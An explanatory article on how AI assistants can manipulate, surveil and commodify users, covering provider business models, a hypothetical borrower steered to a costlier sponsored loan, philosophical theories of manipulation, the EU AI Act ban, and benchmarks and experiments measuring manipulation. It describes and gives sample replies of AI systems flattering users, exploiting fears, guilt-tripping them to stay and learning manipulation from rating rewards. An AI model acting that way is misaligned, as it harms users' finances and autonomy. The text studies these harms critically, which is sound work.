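# Manipulation, surveillance and data commodification by AI assistants

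## AI assistants, companions and the firms behind them

An AI assistant is a conversational AI system that answers questions or carries out tasks for a user. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a firm offers as a friend, partner or confidant, such as the long-running Replika. The provider is the firm that runs an assistant or companion and sets its instructions, data rules and prices. People tell these systems about their debts, illnesses and marriages. Most of them pay nothing, so providers need other sources of income.

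AI assistants can harm users through manipulation, surveillance and data commodification. Manipulation influences people by bypassing or impairing their reasoning, whereas rational persuasion gives them reasons and evidence to weigh. Surveillance, or intrusive monitoring, means recording, inferring or passing on information in ways that break the norms under which people shared it. Data commodification means turning conversations, or access to people based on those conversations, into something that firms buy, sell or use as a business input. These harms often occur together, but each can occur alone.

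### What the systems do and how many people use them

In the 2010s, assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa matched spoken requests to a limited range of functions. Current assistants can respond to almost any request because they run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length study from Google DeepMind and partner institutions, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) reserve the term "advanced AI assistant" for a system that plans and carries out a series of actions for a user, in line with what the user expects. In April 2024, such systems were largely a forecast. By December 2026, OpenAI was selling one, called Dots, with its $20-a-month subscription, as Keverenge reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026). Dots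 are agents inside ChatGPT that have their own cloud computers and keep working after the user closes the app.

Companions use the same technology as assistants, but users come back for the relationship. In Hendrix's *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants* (2024), an interview, Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind recalled a study in which 90% of Replika users regarded their companions as essentially human-like. Those users had sought out a companion app, so the figure does not apply to people who use an assistant for tasks such as spreadsheets. Gabriel said early evidence suggested that such bonds were not necessarily harmful. He worried, however, that a user who opens up to a humanlike agent is also trusting the company behind it, perhaps with deeply personal information, and may later find it hard to stop using the product. He also noted that people were already using general-purpose agents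 as companions, which makes any separate count of companion users uncertain.

ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and OpenAI announced in July that it had passed one billion active users, according to CTV News. By late September the company was reporting 1.2 billion a week, in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Some people are probably counted more than once. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI and academic researchers acknowledged in a 2025 study that their method counted logins and browser cookies, so someone who has two accounts, or who visits on a phone and a laptop without logging in, could appear more than once. Nobody outside the company has a reliable figure for distinct people. But even if a quarter of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, ChatGPT alone would still have 900 million weekly users.

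### The parties to a conversation

A chat with an AI assistant usually involves more than the two parties the user sees. The provider runs the service, stores the text and decides how the assistant should behave. It may build the underlying model itself or rent one from another developer, which then also processes the conversation. An advertiser may pay to promote a product to the user. The provider's site or app may also contain trackers, pieces of code the provider adds that can report the user's activity there to outside companies. Conversations often concern people who never agreed to take part. For example, an assistant with access to a user's inbox can read what their friends and colleagues wrote.

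The model's replies can serve someone else's commercial interests, even though it has none of its own, because the provider trains or chooses the model and writes its instructions.

Gabriel and colleagues argue that a well-designed assistant has to respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who worked on the study, gave Hendrix an example in which an assistant benefits its user but harms other people. Someone wants a quiet anniversary dinner, so the assistant books the restaurant's other tables under invented names. Manipulation, surveillance and data commodification mostly arise when the developer or provider benefits to the user's detriment. This is harder for the user to notice, because the system still appears to be working on their behalf.

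### Four technical parts that matter

The first is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the provider that users do not normally see. The provider's software combines these instructions with the user's message, the conversation so far, notes about the user and any attached documents, and the model generates its reply from all of this text. Most system prompts contain routine instructions, such as what tone to use or which topics to avoid. But a provider could also use the system prompt to tell the model to mention a partner's loans before anyone else's. The user would see only the resulting advice and could not tell which parts of it came from the instruction.

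A language model does not by itself retain anything from one chat to the next, so the provider's software saves facts or past conversations and inserts the relevant ones into later prompts. This spares users from repeating themselves, and Keverenge counts the memory feature among the reasons to pay for a Dot, which can draw on what ChatGPT has stored about a person's work. But a remark from March can also shape a recommendation in October, and the provider holds a growing file on each user.

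Training on feedback changes the model itself. Users rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or choose the better of two, and providers also pay people to make such comparisons. In a common version of the method, developers use these judgements to train a second model that predicts how highly people will rate a reply, then adjust the assistant's model to produce replies with higher predicted ratings. This rewards replies that people like when they read them, whether or not the advice later proves useful, so a flattering reply can score higher than a correct one. An auditor can read a system prompt and a provider can rewrite it in a minute, but a tendency learned in training is stored in billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read as text. The provider may never have intended it.

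Tools let an assistant take actions such as searching the web or the user's mail. The model writes a request in a set format, the provider's software carries it out, and the result is added to the prompt. A Dot with access to an inbox can detect that a recent purchase has gone on sale, and with permission it can fill in saved passwords. It can also start a conversation unprompted. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises an assistant that will "find ways to help before you ask".

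Dots have also been able to shop since November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that keeps the user's card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. These checks guard against purchases the user never agreed to, but not against those the user agreed to on slanted advice. Steele also reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, which would give them fewer chances to review the agent's choices.

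Each of these parts tends to move information off the user's device. The campaign group Privacy International points out in *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* that assistants become more useful as they gain access to more apps and sensors, and that many tasks need more computing power than a phone can supply. Amazon, for instance, now processes all requests to its Alexa+ assistant on its servers. The group warns that once data reaches a provider's servers, the provider may use it to train models, or staff and contractors may look at it. Wide access also attracts criminals, who can hide instructions to the model in a web page or an audio file. This is a serious problem, but it is separate from the harms that a provider's ordinary business can cause.

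### How providers earn money

Subscriptions are the most familiar source of income. OpenAI said in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers. That is roughly one in twelve weekly users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The total includes business plans, but the company has not said how many. According to OpenAI, sales to businesses made up more than 40% of its revenue earlier in the year. Companion apps commonly add in-app purchases, such as extra features or virtual gifts for the character. Conversations are a less visible source of value, because a provider can use them to improve its next model, and a better model attracts more customers.

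That leaves around eleven users in twelve who cost money to serve and pay nothing. Advertising is the obvious way to earn money from them, and it has grown quickly. OpenAI's advertising pilot reached a pace of $100 million a year in under six weeks. This was small compared with subscriptions, since the company's 50 million subscribers at the time would bring in $3 billion a year at only $5 a month each. But by 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform, which was available in 89 countries, according to Radar Digital. The advertisements appear only on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost paid plan, so some paying users see them too.

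Meta's agent, Muse, is free, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the company plans to take a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

A provider's incentives depend on how it makes money. A provider funded by subscriptions gains when users renew, which can result from good advice or from dependence. An advertiser pays for a particular result, such as a view, a click or a sale. If the assistant's replies can affect that result, the provider earns more when the user picks the sponsored option (the product the assistant favours because an advertiser pays for this or the provider instructs it to), whether or not it is the best one. A provider that takes a cut of every transaction gains when users buy something rather than nothing, even if it doesn't favour any seller.

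Users may leave an assistant if they catch it giving paid advice, but they rarely see the advice they would have received without the sponsor. A provider can also keep advertisements in a labelled box that has no effect on the reply. Privacy International expects advertising to be central to assistants because Google and Meta make their money from it and Amazon earns from placement in its marketplace. That is an inference from the companies' other businesses, and it does not show that any assistant's advice is biased. It does give a reason to check product recommendations for bias, since OpenAI says that many of its users turn to ChatGPT to compare products and decide what to buy.

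### A lost job and a loan

In a hypothetical case, Ruth lost her job at a furniture warehouse on Thursday, and her rent is due in nine days. Late on Sunday night she opens a free AI assistant, explains her situation and asks whether she should borrow $2,000.

Her first message is already valuable because it contains her employment status, her shortage of cash and her deadline. It is now stored on the provider's servers. Software could infer from the hour and the wording that she is anxious. If the page has a tracker, an outside company may learn that she visited it, and perhaps the title of the chat.

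Next, the provider's software assembles the prompt. It might add from memory that she asked about panic attacks in the spring. The system prompt might include an instruction to mention a lender that has a deal with the provider.

A disinterested adviser would probably reply by asking whether her landlord would wait, checking what unemployment benefit she could claim, and comparing the full cost of any loan. Suppose that a credit union would lend her the money for a year at 12% interest, while the partner lender charges 36% and pays the provider $60 for each new borrower. Repaying in equal monthly instalments, she would pay about $130 in interest to the credit union or about $410 to the partner, so the provider would earn $60 if she chose the loan that costs her about $280 more. The assistant could steer her towards that loan by listing it first, leaving out the interest rate, or telling her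 that she has to decide tonight. Even without a sponsor, it could give her bad advice if feedback training has produced a model that agrees with worried people because they rate agreement highly.

A labelled advertisement for a different lender, matched to the subject of the chat, may appear below the reply. If Ruth decides to apply, the assistant may offer to fill in the form, which requires access to her mail and bank statements, and the provider may collect a fee when the loan goes through. The conversation can influence which advertisements she sees in the following weeks, remain in the assistant's memory as a note that she is short of money, and be used to train a later model.

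Ruth could experience any one of these harms without the others. If the assistant advises her honestly but a tracker passes the chat's title to an outside company, she has been surveilled but not manipulated. A companion that answers her "good night" with a guilt-inducing plea to stay may manipulate her without storing anything she says. A provider might also ask her clearly for permission to train its next model on the conversation, get it, and keep giving her sound advice. It would be using a conversation from her worst week as a business input without deceiving or spying on her. Whether that wrongs her depends on how much her consent counts when she needs an answer that night.

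## What makes influence manipulative

Not all the ways an assistant could steer Ruth towards the partner lender would be manipulative. Philosophers generally place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what sets it apart. For example, an AI companion that openly makes its user feel guilty for leaving is not manipulative on one leading account, while much ordinary sales talk is manipulative on another.

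### One recommendation, five replies

Suppose the provider always wants the same result, an application to the partner lender. Suppose also that the partner pays out the next day, the credit union takes about a week, and either loan would arrive before the rent is due.

| Form of influence | The assistant's reply | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | "This lender pays us for new borrowers. It pays out tomorrow and the credit union takes a week, but it costs about $280 more, so choose it only if you can't wait." | Gives Ruth reasons she can check and reject |
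| Nudging | "Here are both loans with their full costs." The partner's loan comes first, with a tick already in its box. | Arranges the choice without removing an option or changing its price |
| Deception | "Credit unions don't lend to people who are out of work." | Gives her a false belief |
| Coercion | "Apply to this lender now, or I'll delete the benefit claim you've been drafting here." | Leaves her one acceptable option |
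| Manipulation without a lie | "You told me in the spring how bad the panic attacks get. Do you really want another week of this? This lender can end it tomorrow." | Uses her fear to make a small advantage look decisive |

Rational persuasion is open about its goals and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). The persuasive reply to Ruth meets that standard even though it promotes a sponsored option, because it discloses the fee and the extra cost.

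*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, as do Akbulut and colleagues. But manipulation can also work through true statements. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane mentions some recent crashes.

Coercion leaves the victim's reasoning intact. If the assistant threatened to delete Ruth's benefit claim, she would know exactly why she was applying for the loan. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine could also coerce people who depend on it by hiding some results. An assistant that never mentioned the credit union would fit that description, but calling it coercion seems wrong. Ruth would not feel forced, because she would not know that an option was missing. She would have a false picture of her choices, which is closer to deception.

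Nudges are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that fewer patients would agree if they heard about a 10% fatality rate. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. The encyclopedia replies that passengers in a crowded subway car inevitably bump into each other, but this does not entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. Similarly, an assistant has to list one of the loans first, but an order that the provider picks because it sells the more expensive loan still needs a justification.

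### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They call an influence covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. They accept that such influence can cost people money, but think the deeper harm is to people's autonomy.

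This account clearly distinguishes manipulation, which is hidden, from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. It also suits AI assistants, since users do not normally see the system prompt. If the provider deleted the sentence about its fee from the persuasive reply, the rest would still be true, but Ruth would mistake a paid placement for disinterested advice.

Open guilt-tripping is the hardest case for this account. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. He hides nothing, yet most people would say he manipulated her. An AI companion that answers "good night" by pleading with the user to stay works in the same way.

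Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that if Janice could not resist, her father coerced her, and if she could, she made her own decision for a bad reason. Neither description fits very well, because her father did not take any option away and was not really offering her an argument. A more promising version of the view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Radim Belohrad, requires only that the influencer's intention be hidden. That would cover a companion whose user notices the plea but does not realise that the provider wrote it to lengthen sessions, but not one whose user knows this and stays anyway. Klenk describes a similar case, in which a marketing expert approaching thirty recognises the targeted advertisements for baby products, knows that they exist for profit, and still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

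Klenk also objects to where the account places responsibility. If manipulation has to be successfully hidden, a salesman's trick stops being manipulation when the buyer sees through it, even though the salesman has done the same thing. Lawmakers who accepted this might decide to train users to spot tricks and leave the people who use them alone. Defining manipulation as an *attempt* at hidden influence would avoid this problem, though Klenk notes that Susser and colleagues reserve the word for attempts that succeed.

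### Beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to three levers, each with an ideal setting. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move one of another person's levers away from its ideal. On his account, beliefs should be true, and the ones a person attends to should be relevant to the decision. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

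This view can account for guilt-tripping, because distorting someone's emotions can be wrong even when they can see it happening. One of Noggle's examples closely resembles the reply about panic attacks. Jill fears that her employer is about to lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack brings up her job so that her anxiety will make her easier to bully. He tells her nothing false or new, but he makes her fear weigh heavily in a decision it has no bearing on. In Ruth's case the fear has some bearing on the decision, since a week's wait would be unpleasant, but the reply gives it far more weight than a week's wait deserves.

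One difficulty with the account is who decides what the ideal settings are. Noggle's answer is the influencer. He compares manipulation to lying: people who say false things they believe are mistaken but not lying, and people who sincerely try to persuade others to adopt a bad outlook are not manipulating them. He accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not act manipulatively, though the racist may be doing something worse. This answer is hard to apply to an AI assistant, because a language model may have no view about how worried Ruth ought to be, in which case nothing it writes could be manipulative on Noggle's account. Looking to the provider's staff instead may not help, since they might honestly believe that a fast loan is best for anxious people.

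Noggle admits that his test is hard to apply because it requires knowing someone's state of mind. He concludes that society should encourage people to examine their own motives and should not rely much on blame or punishment. That advice suits friends better than firms, but a firm's motives can be easier to establish, since it may have written them down in a system prompt, a sales target or the results of a product test.

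Noggle considered two other standards, the target's own ideals and objective ideals. He rejected the first partly because it would mean that people often manipulate others without knowing it, and thought the second unpromising because reasonable people disagree about which emotions are appropriate. Both problems are less serious for a company that can test its product on thousands of users. It can find out whether customers would endorse the way its assistant talked them into a loan, and some facts, such as the total cost of borrowing, are relevant by anyone's standard. Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as inducing a "faulty mental state", a phrase from Noggle's 2025 book. They look for manipulative cues in the model's text, so they don't have to settle what the model believes.

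### Careless influence

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it will reveal to that person any reasons there may be for doing so. The influence can be open or hidden, and can even benefit the person, because whether it is manipulative depends on why the influencer chose the method.

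He illustrates the test with reminders from the meditation app Headspace. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they show users a reason to meditate, but they are if the designers would have sent them anyway to increase use of the app. The test also applies to the reply about panic attacks. If the provider kept that wording because more people applied, it would clearly have done so even if the wording told Ruth nothing useful about the loan, which makes the reply manipulative by this test.

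The account easily covers guilt trips and unwelcome advertisements, but it also covers much else. Klenk acknowledges that very many sales would count as manipulative, because sellers rarely aim to reveal a buyer's reasons. So would a parent's tricks for getting a small child into a coat. He answers that "manipulative" should describe how an influence works and leave open whether it is wrong. That is consistent, but it makes the word much less useful to a regulator, who would need a further theory to distinguish wrongful manipulation from harmless cases like the parent's.

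Klenk's account also has an odd result for AI assistants trained on people's ratings. Suppose such an assistant gives Ruth an accurate comparison of the two loans, but training favoured the comparison only because users like tables. The influence is then hard to call anything but careless, although Ruth now has every reason she needs. Klenk suspected in 2021 that machines might be unable to aim at revealing reasons, since most of them could not even grasp causation. Current assistants routinely explain causes and weigh reasons, so this ground for doubt is weaker. But Klenk's test depends on why a reply was produced, and a model that can state reasons may still produce a reply because it pleases users.

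### Whether a model needs intentions

All three accounts grew out of cases in which a person manipulates someone. When a provider writes the instruction to frighten borrowers, the intention is the provider's and the model is its tool. The accounts are harder to apply when a model has learned to manipulate without anyone intending it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this can happen when a model imitates manipulative passages in its training text, such as scenes from novels, or when it learns that manipulation earns approval from the people who rate its replies.

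Some researchers analyse manipulative behaviour along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. A causal influence diagram can represent this, using arrows to show what affects what. In a simple diagram for an assistant, one arrow would run from the reply to the user's mood and another from the mood to the rating that serves as the reward. Because the reply affects the rating through the user's mood, the system has an incentive to control that mood. It may not learn to do so if training is too short or the model is too weak. A system trained on results over many months has more opportunities to exploit the incentive than one trained on single replies, since a single reply is unlikely to make anyone dependent.

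Carroll and colleagues define intent in a way that does not require a mind. A system intends a behaviour if observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One way to test for this is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts. For example, engineers could move the $60 fee from the partner lender to the credit union. If the assistant then starts using Ruth's fear to sell the credit union's loan, it was using the frightening language to earn the fee. If it still uses that language to sell the partner lender's loan, or uses it at random, another explanation is more likely. Carroll and colleagues stress that calling this "intent" does not shift responsibility from the designers to the system.

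Covertness and harm are also difficult criteria to apply. Users may not know how a model reaches its answers, how its developer trained it, or even that it is operating, and it is unclear which of these should count as covertness. Even the designers do not fully understand their models, so a loose definition would make every reply covert. Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. This is fairly easy for a loan, but for someone's political opinions it means deciding which changes are for the worse, and people will disagree about that along political lines.

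Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, does not treat intent as necessary for manipulation. The paper defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence by an AI system on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs, without the user's full awareness. This influence may build up over many conversations, and it can reach very many people at once. Cheong argues that because many parties shape a model, from those who collect its data to those who deploy it, a manipulative effect may not trace back to any one party's decision. Cheong cites an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about the effects of social media, some of them with a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant's suggestions changed both what its users wrote and what they thought afterwards. The researchers introduced the bias on purpose, but the same bias resulting from careless data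 collection would presumably have influenced people just as much.

The obvious objection is that this counts far too much as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that tries out behaviours at random during training and once does something covert and harmful that would also have earned it a reward. Calling this manipulation seems wrong, because it was an accident and not a pattern. Cheong's definition is broader still, since it does not require harm. A maths tutor that orders exercises to build a pupil's confidence is designed to influence the pupil's beliefs, and the pupil probably does not notice. Cheong replies that the absence of a clear intention does not reduce the effect on the user, and that looking at outcomes makes it easier to find out which of the many parties contributed to it. This is a good argument for investigating unintended effects, but not for calling both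 the tutor and the frightening loan advice manipulative. The definition is also too narrow in one respect, because it still requires that users lack full awareness and so has trouble with the open guilt trip.

A standard of foreseeability avoids most of these problems. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of chatbots, lists several places to look for the intention behind an AI system, including its designers, the product's purpose and, as in negligence law, the effects that someone could have foreseen. Under this last approach, a single accidental reply would not count. A provider that saw in its own tests that the assistant frightened borrowers, and released it anyway, would be responsible even if nobody had planned the behaviour. Applying this standard requires access to the tests. Courts may also want proof of intent. Most American law against deceptive trading does not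 formally require it, but judges still treat it as key evidence, according to work by the legal scholar Lauren Willis that Carroll and colleagues cite.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Ruth might read the reply about her panic attacks, recognise the manipulation and go to the credit union. She would have lost nothing, but something bad still seems to have happened. Akbulut and colleagues, who build on a 2024 taxonomy by Seliem El-Sayed and others, deal with such cases by separating two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in the attempt to get around someone's reasoning, so every manipulative attempt involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against their interests.

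If Ruth takes the more expensive loan because the reply frightened her, she suffers both process harm and about $280 of outcome harm. If an assistant frightened her into phoning her landlord, who then gave her another month, she would suffer process harm but end up better off. Honest advice can also turn out badly, for instance if the credit union unexpectedly rejects her, but manipulation would not have caused that loss.

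Akbulut and colleagues call manipulation *pro tanto* harmful, even when it fails, because it doesn't respect the person's ability to deliberate. *Pro tanto* means that the harm counts against manipulation but other considerations can outweigh it. One could accept that a failed attempt is wrong and still reserve the word "harm" for actual damage. Distinguishing attempts from damage is useful either way, because before releasing a model, a developer can observe how often it tries to manipulate people, while the damage may appear only later. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure the two separately, and their experiments show why neither measure can substitute for the other.

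### The ban in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative practices since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour, but not a deceptive or subliminal technique. Both provisions apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so.

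While the Act was still in draft, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposed using incentives, intent and covertness to decide which techniques are "purposefully" manipulative. It warned against relying too heavily on covertness, again because of guilt trips. The final text requires less intent than "purposefully" suggests. A technique's effect is enough, and the preamble says that the provider need not have meant to cause significant harm. In its February 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts, the European Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone designing them in.

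The requirement of significant harm excludes far more. As Akbulut and colleagues observe, it ties the ban mainly to outcomes, so process harm alone is not enough. A companion's plea that keeps an adult talking for another ten minutes would normally fall outside the ban, however manipulative it is. Repeated pleas could fall within it, because ten minutes a night comes to about 60 hours a year and the preamble recognises harm that accumulates over time. *Manipulation and the AI Act* makes a similar point about apps that hold people's attention, arguing that years of scrolling are not trivial even if a single missed load of laundry is.

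Ruth's loan is a closer case. The Act sets no threshold for a significant financial loss. Losing $280 would matter little to most people with a salary, but it could make someone who has just lost her job fall behind on the rent, and Article 5(1)(b) specifically mentions a person's economic situation. If Ruth saw through the reply and borrowed from the credit union, she would suffer no financial harm. The provider could still be breaking the law if it used the same wording on thousands of other unemployed borrowers and serious losses were likely.

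Small losses spread over many people are the hardest to fit into the test. If an assistant manipulated ten million users into each paying $3 too much for a phone charger, they would lose $30 million in total, but no one would lose enough to notice. Article 5(1)(a) does mention harm to a group of persons, so one could argue that the total should count. Consumer law may be easier to apply, because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. It prohibits traders from misleading or unduly pressuring consumers into purchases they would not otherwise have made.

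## How manipulation by AI models is measured

Applying a rule like the AI Act's ban requires evidence of what a model writes and how its replies affect people. A model's propensity is how often it uses manipulative cues, such as false urgency or appeals to guilt. Its efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after they talk with it. Propensity is a proxy for process harm, and efficacy for outcome harm.

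Researchers can send a model test prompts and score its replies. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but it can't measure whether manipulation works because no one is there to be persuaded. Experiments in which people talk with the model can measure both its behaviour and its effect on them, but only in a staged setting. Researchers can also analyse logs of real conversations, in which people make real decisions but seldom reveal what they later believed or did.

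### Test prompts

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models for dark patterns, a term from web design for features that steer users against their own intentions. They wrote prompts meant to provoke six such patterns and had language models generate more in the same style, for a total of 660. Each tested model answered every prompt once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o then judged whether each reply showed the pattern, and human experts checked samples of their verdicts.

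| Pattern | What the judges looked for | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | A summary or rewording that changes the meaning of the user's text | 79% |
| User retention | Attempts to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Harmful material, such as a story someone could use as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Suggestions that the chatbot is a person | 35% |
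| Brand bias | Favourable treatment of the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Even slight dishonesty that reinforces the user's views | 13% |

The average across the six patterns was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The prompts were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures do not show how often assistants manipulate people in ordinary use. One of the patterns, harmful generation, is also questionable as a measure of manipulation, since a user who asks for misinformation and gets it has not been manipulated. Without it, the average is 47%.

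The results also depend on the choice of judges. All three judges were among the models tested, and the Gemini judge found less brand bias in Gemini's replies than the other two did. Kran and colleagues could not test the private system prompts of commercial products, which would contain any instruction to favour a sponsor.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 newer models, including four from September 2026, on a related set of behaviours. The prompts were 322 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 647 variants that language models wrote from other WildChat messages. Claude Opus 4.6 checked the replies for nine faults, such as flattery, claims to have emotions, and offers to replace human company.

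Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%, while the open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models failed around 60%. The order of the models hardly changed when another company's model did the judging. Grok-3, released 19 months before Grok-4.7, had failed 67.3%, so a developer can evidently reduce these behaviours quickly. But even Grok-4.7 failed 53.1% of the checks on whether it disclosed being an AI to users who seemed to be treating it as a person.

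These percentages also overstate how common the faults are in everyday use, because Huang and colleagues kept only checks that at least one of three older models had failed. They describe a failure as behaviour that earlier research links to risk, so a failure is weaker evidence than a finding that a user was harmed. A frightening reply gets the same benchmark score whether Ruth goes to the credit union anyway or takes the expensive loan.

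*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the effect of manipulation by simulating the user. GPT-4o plays a person with a set personality and weaknesses, who talks for four turns with one of 13 models. That model has a private instruction stating its main objective. GPT-4o also scores the dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies. A separate index, from 0 to 1, measures how well the simulated user resisted. Across 65 averages, one for each model in each of five types of scenario, total manipulation and resistance had a correlation of −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

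GPT-4o both simulates the users and does the judging, so the correlation may largely reflect one model's predictions of how manipulated people behave. With real users, it would be strong evidence that manipulation works. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may lack the irrationality and resistance of real ones.

The benchmark is more informative about the effects of system prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher for emotional blackmail and fostering dependency when Yue and colleagues told it to pursue goals such as steering users towards an option or making them more dependent, and lower when they told it to respect users' autonomy. The same instructions made almost no difference to how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4, so a provider's instructions may affect some models much more than others.

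### An experiment with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the US and India). They recruited participants through crowd-working platforms.

Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave their opinion again. About a third learned by turning over six cards that together favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini. Under non-explicit steering, the model's system prompt included a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Under explicit steering, the prompt included instructions to pursue the covert goal with specific manipulative cues.

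The researchers counted a belief as flipped if a participant began on the opposite side of 50 from the goal and ended on the same side as the goal. They counted it as strengthened if a participant began neutral or on the goal's side and moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. For example, a participant who began at 60 in favour of a policy had to reach 80.

Participants then had a chance to act on their opinions. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate some of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group that shared their final view. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra $1 on their chosen strategy, believing that a replay of past markets might double or halve it. In health, they chose between two supplements, and could ask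 for a consultation or give up part of their bonus for a short trial. The researchers explained afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratio, explicit steering against cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 |
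| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 |

An odds ratio of 1 means that talking with the model had the same effect as reading the cards. In finance, 327 people flipped under explicit steering and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. Among the card readers, 153 flipped and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44.

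Conversations with Gemini clearly changed opinions about policy and finance more than the cards did. The effect on behaviour was smaller. People who talked with the model were more likely to stake their bonus, and about 40% of them signed a policy petition, compared with 34% of card readers. The differences in donations and supplement trials were small enough to be due to chance.

Akbulut and colleagues' conclusion that Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health depends heavily on the cards it was compared with. Explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of 49% of eligible participants in finance, a smaller share than in policy or health. The odds ratio was highest in finance because so few card readers there strengthened their beliefs. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were much more persuasive. Gemini also performed worse in health,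 where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable, possibly because its safety training made it cautious. Under non-explicit steering, it strengthened fewer beliefs about supplements than the cards did.

Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American samples differed from each other in only five. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to commit money even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons combine people who talked with Gemini and people who read the cards, so they show that the samples responded differently to one-sided information, but not whether Gemini was more effective in one country than another.

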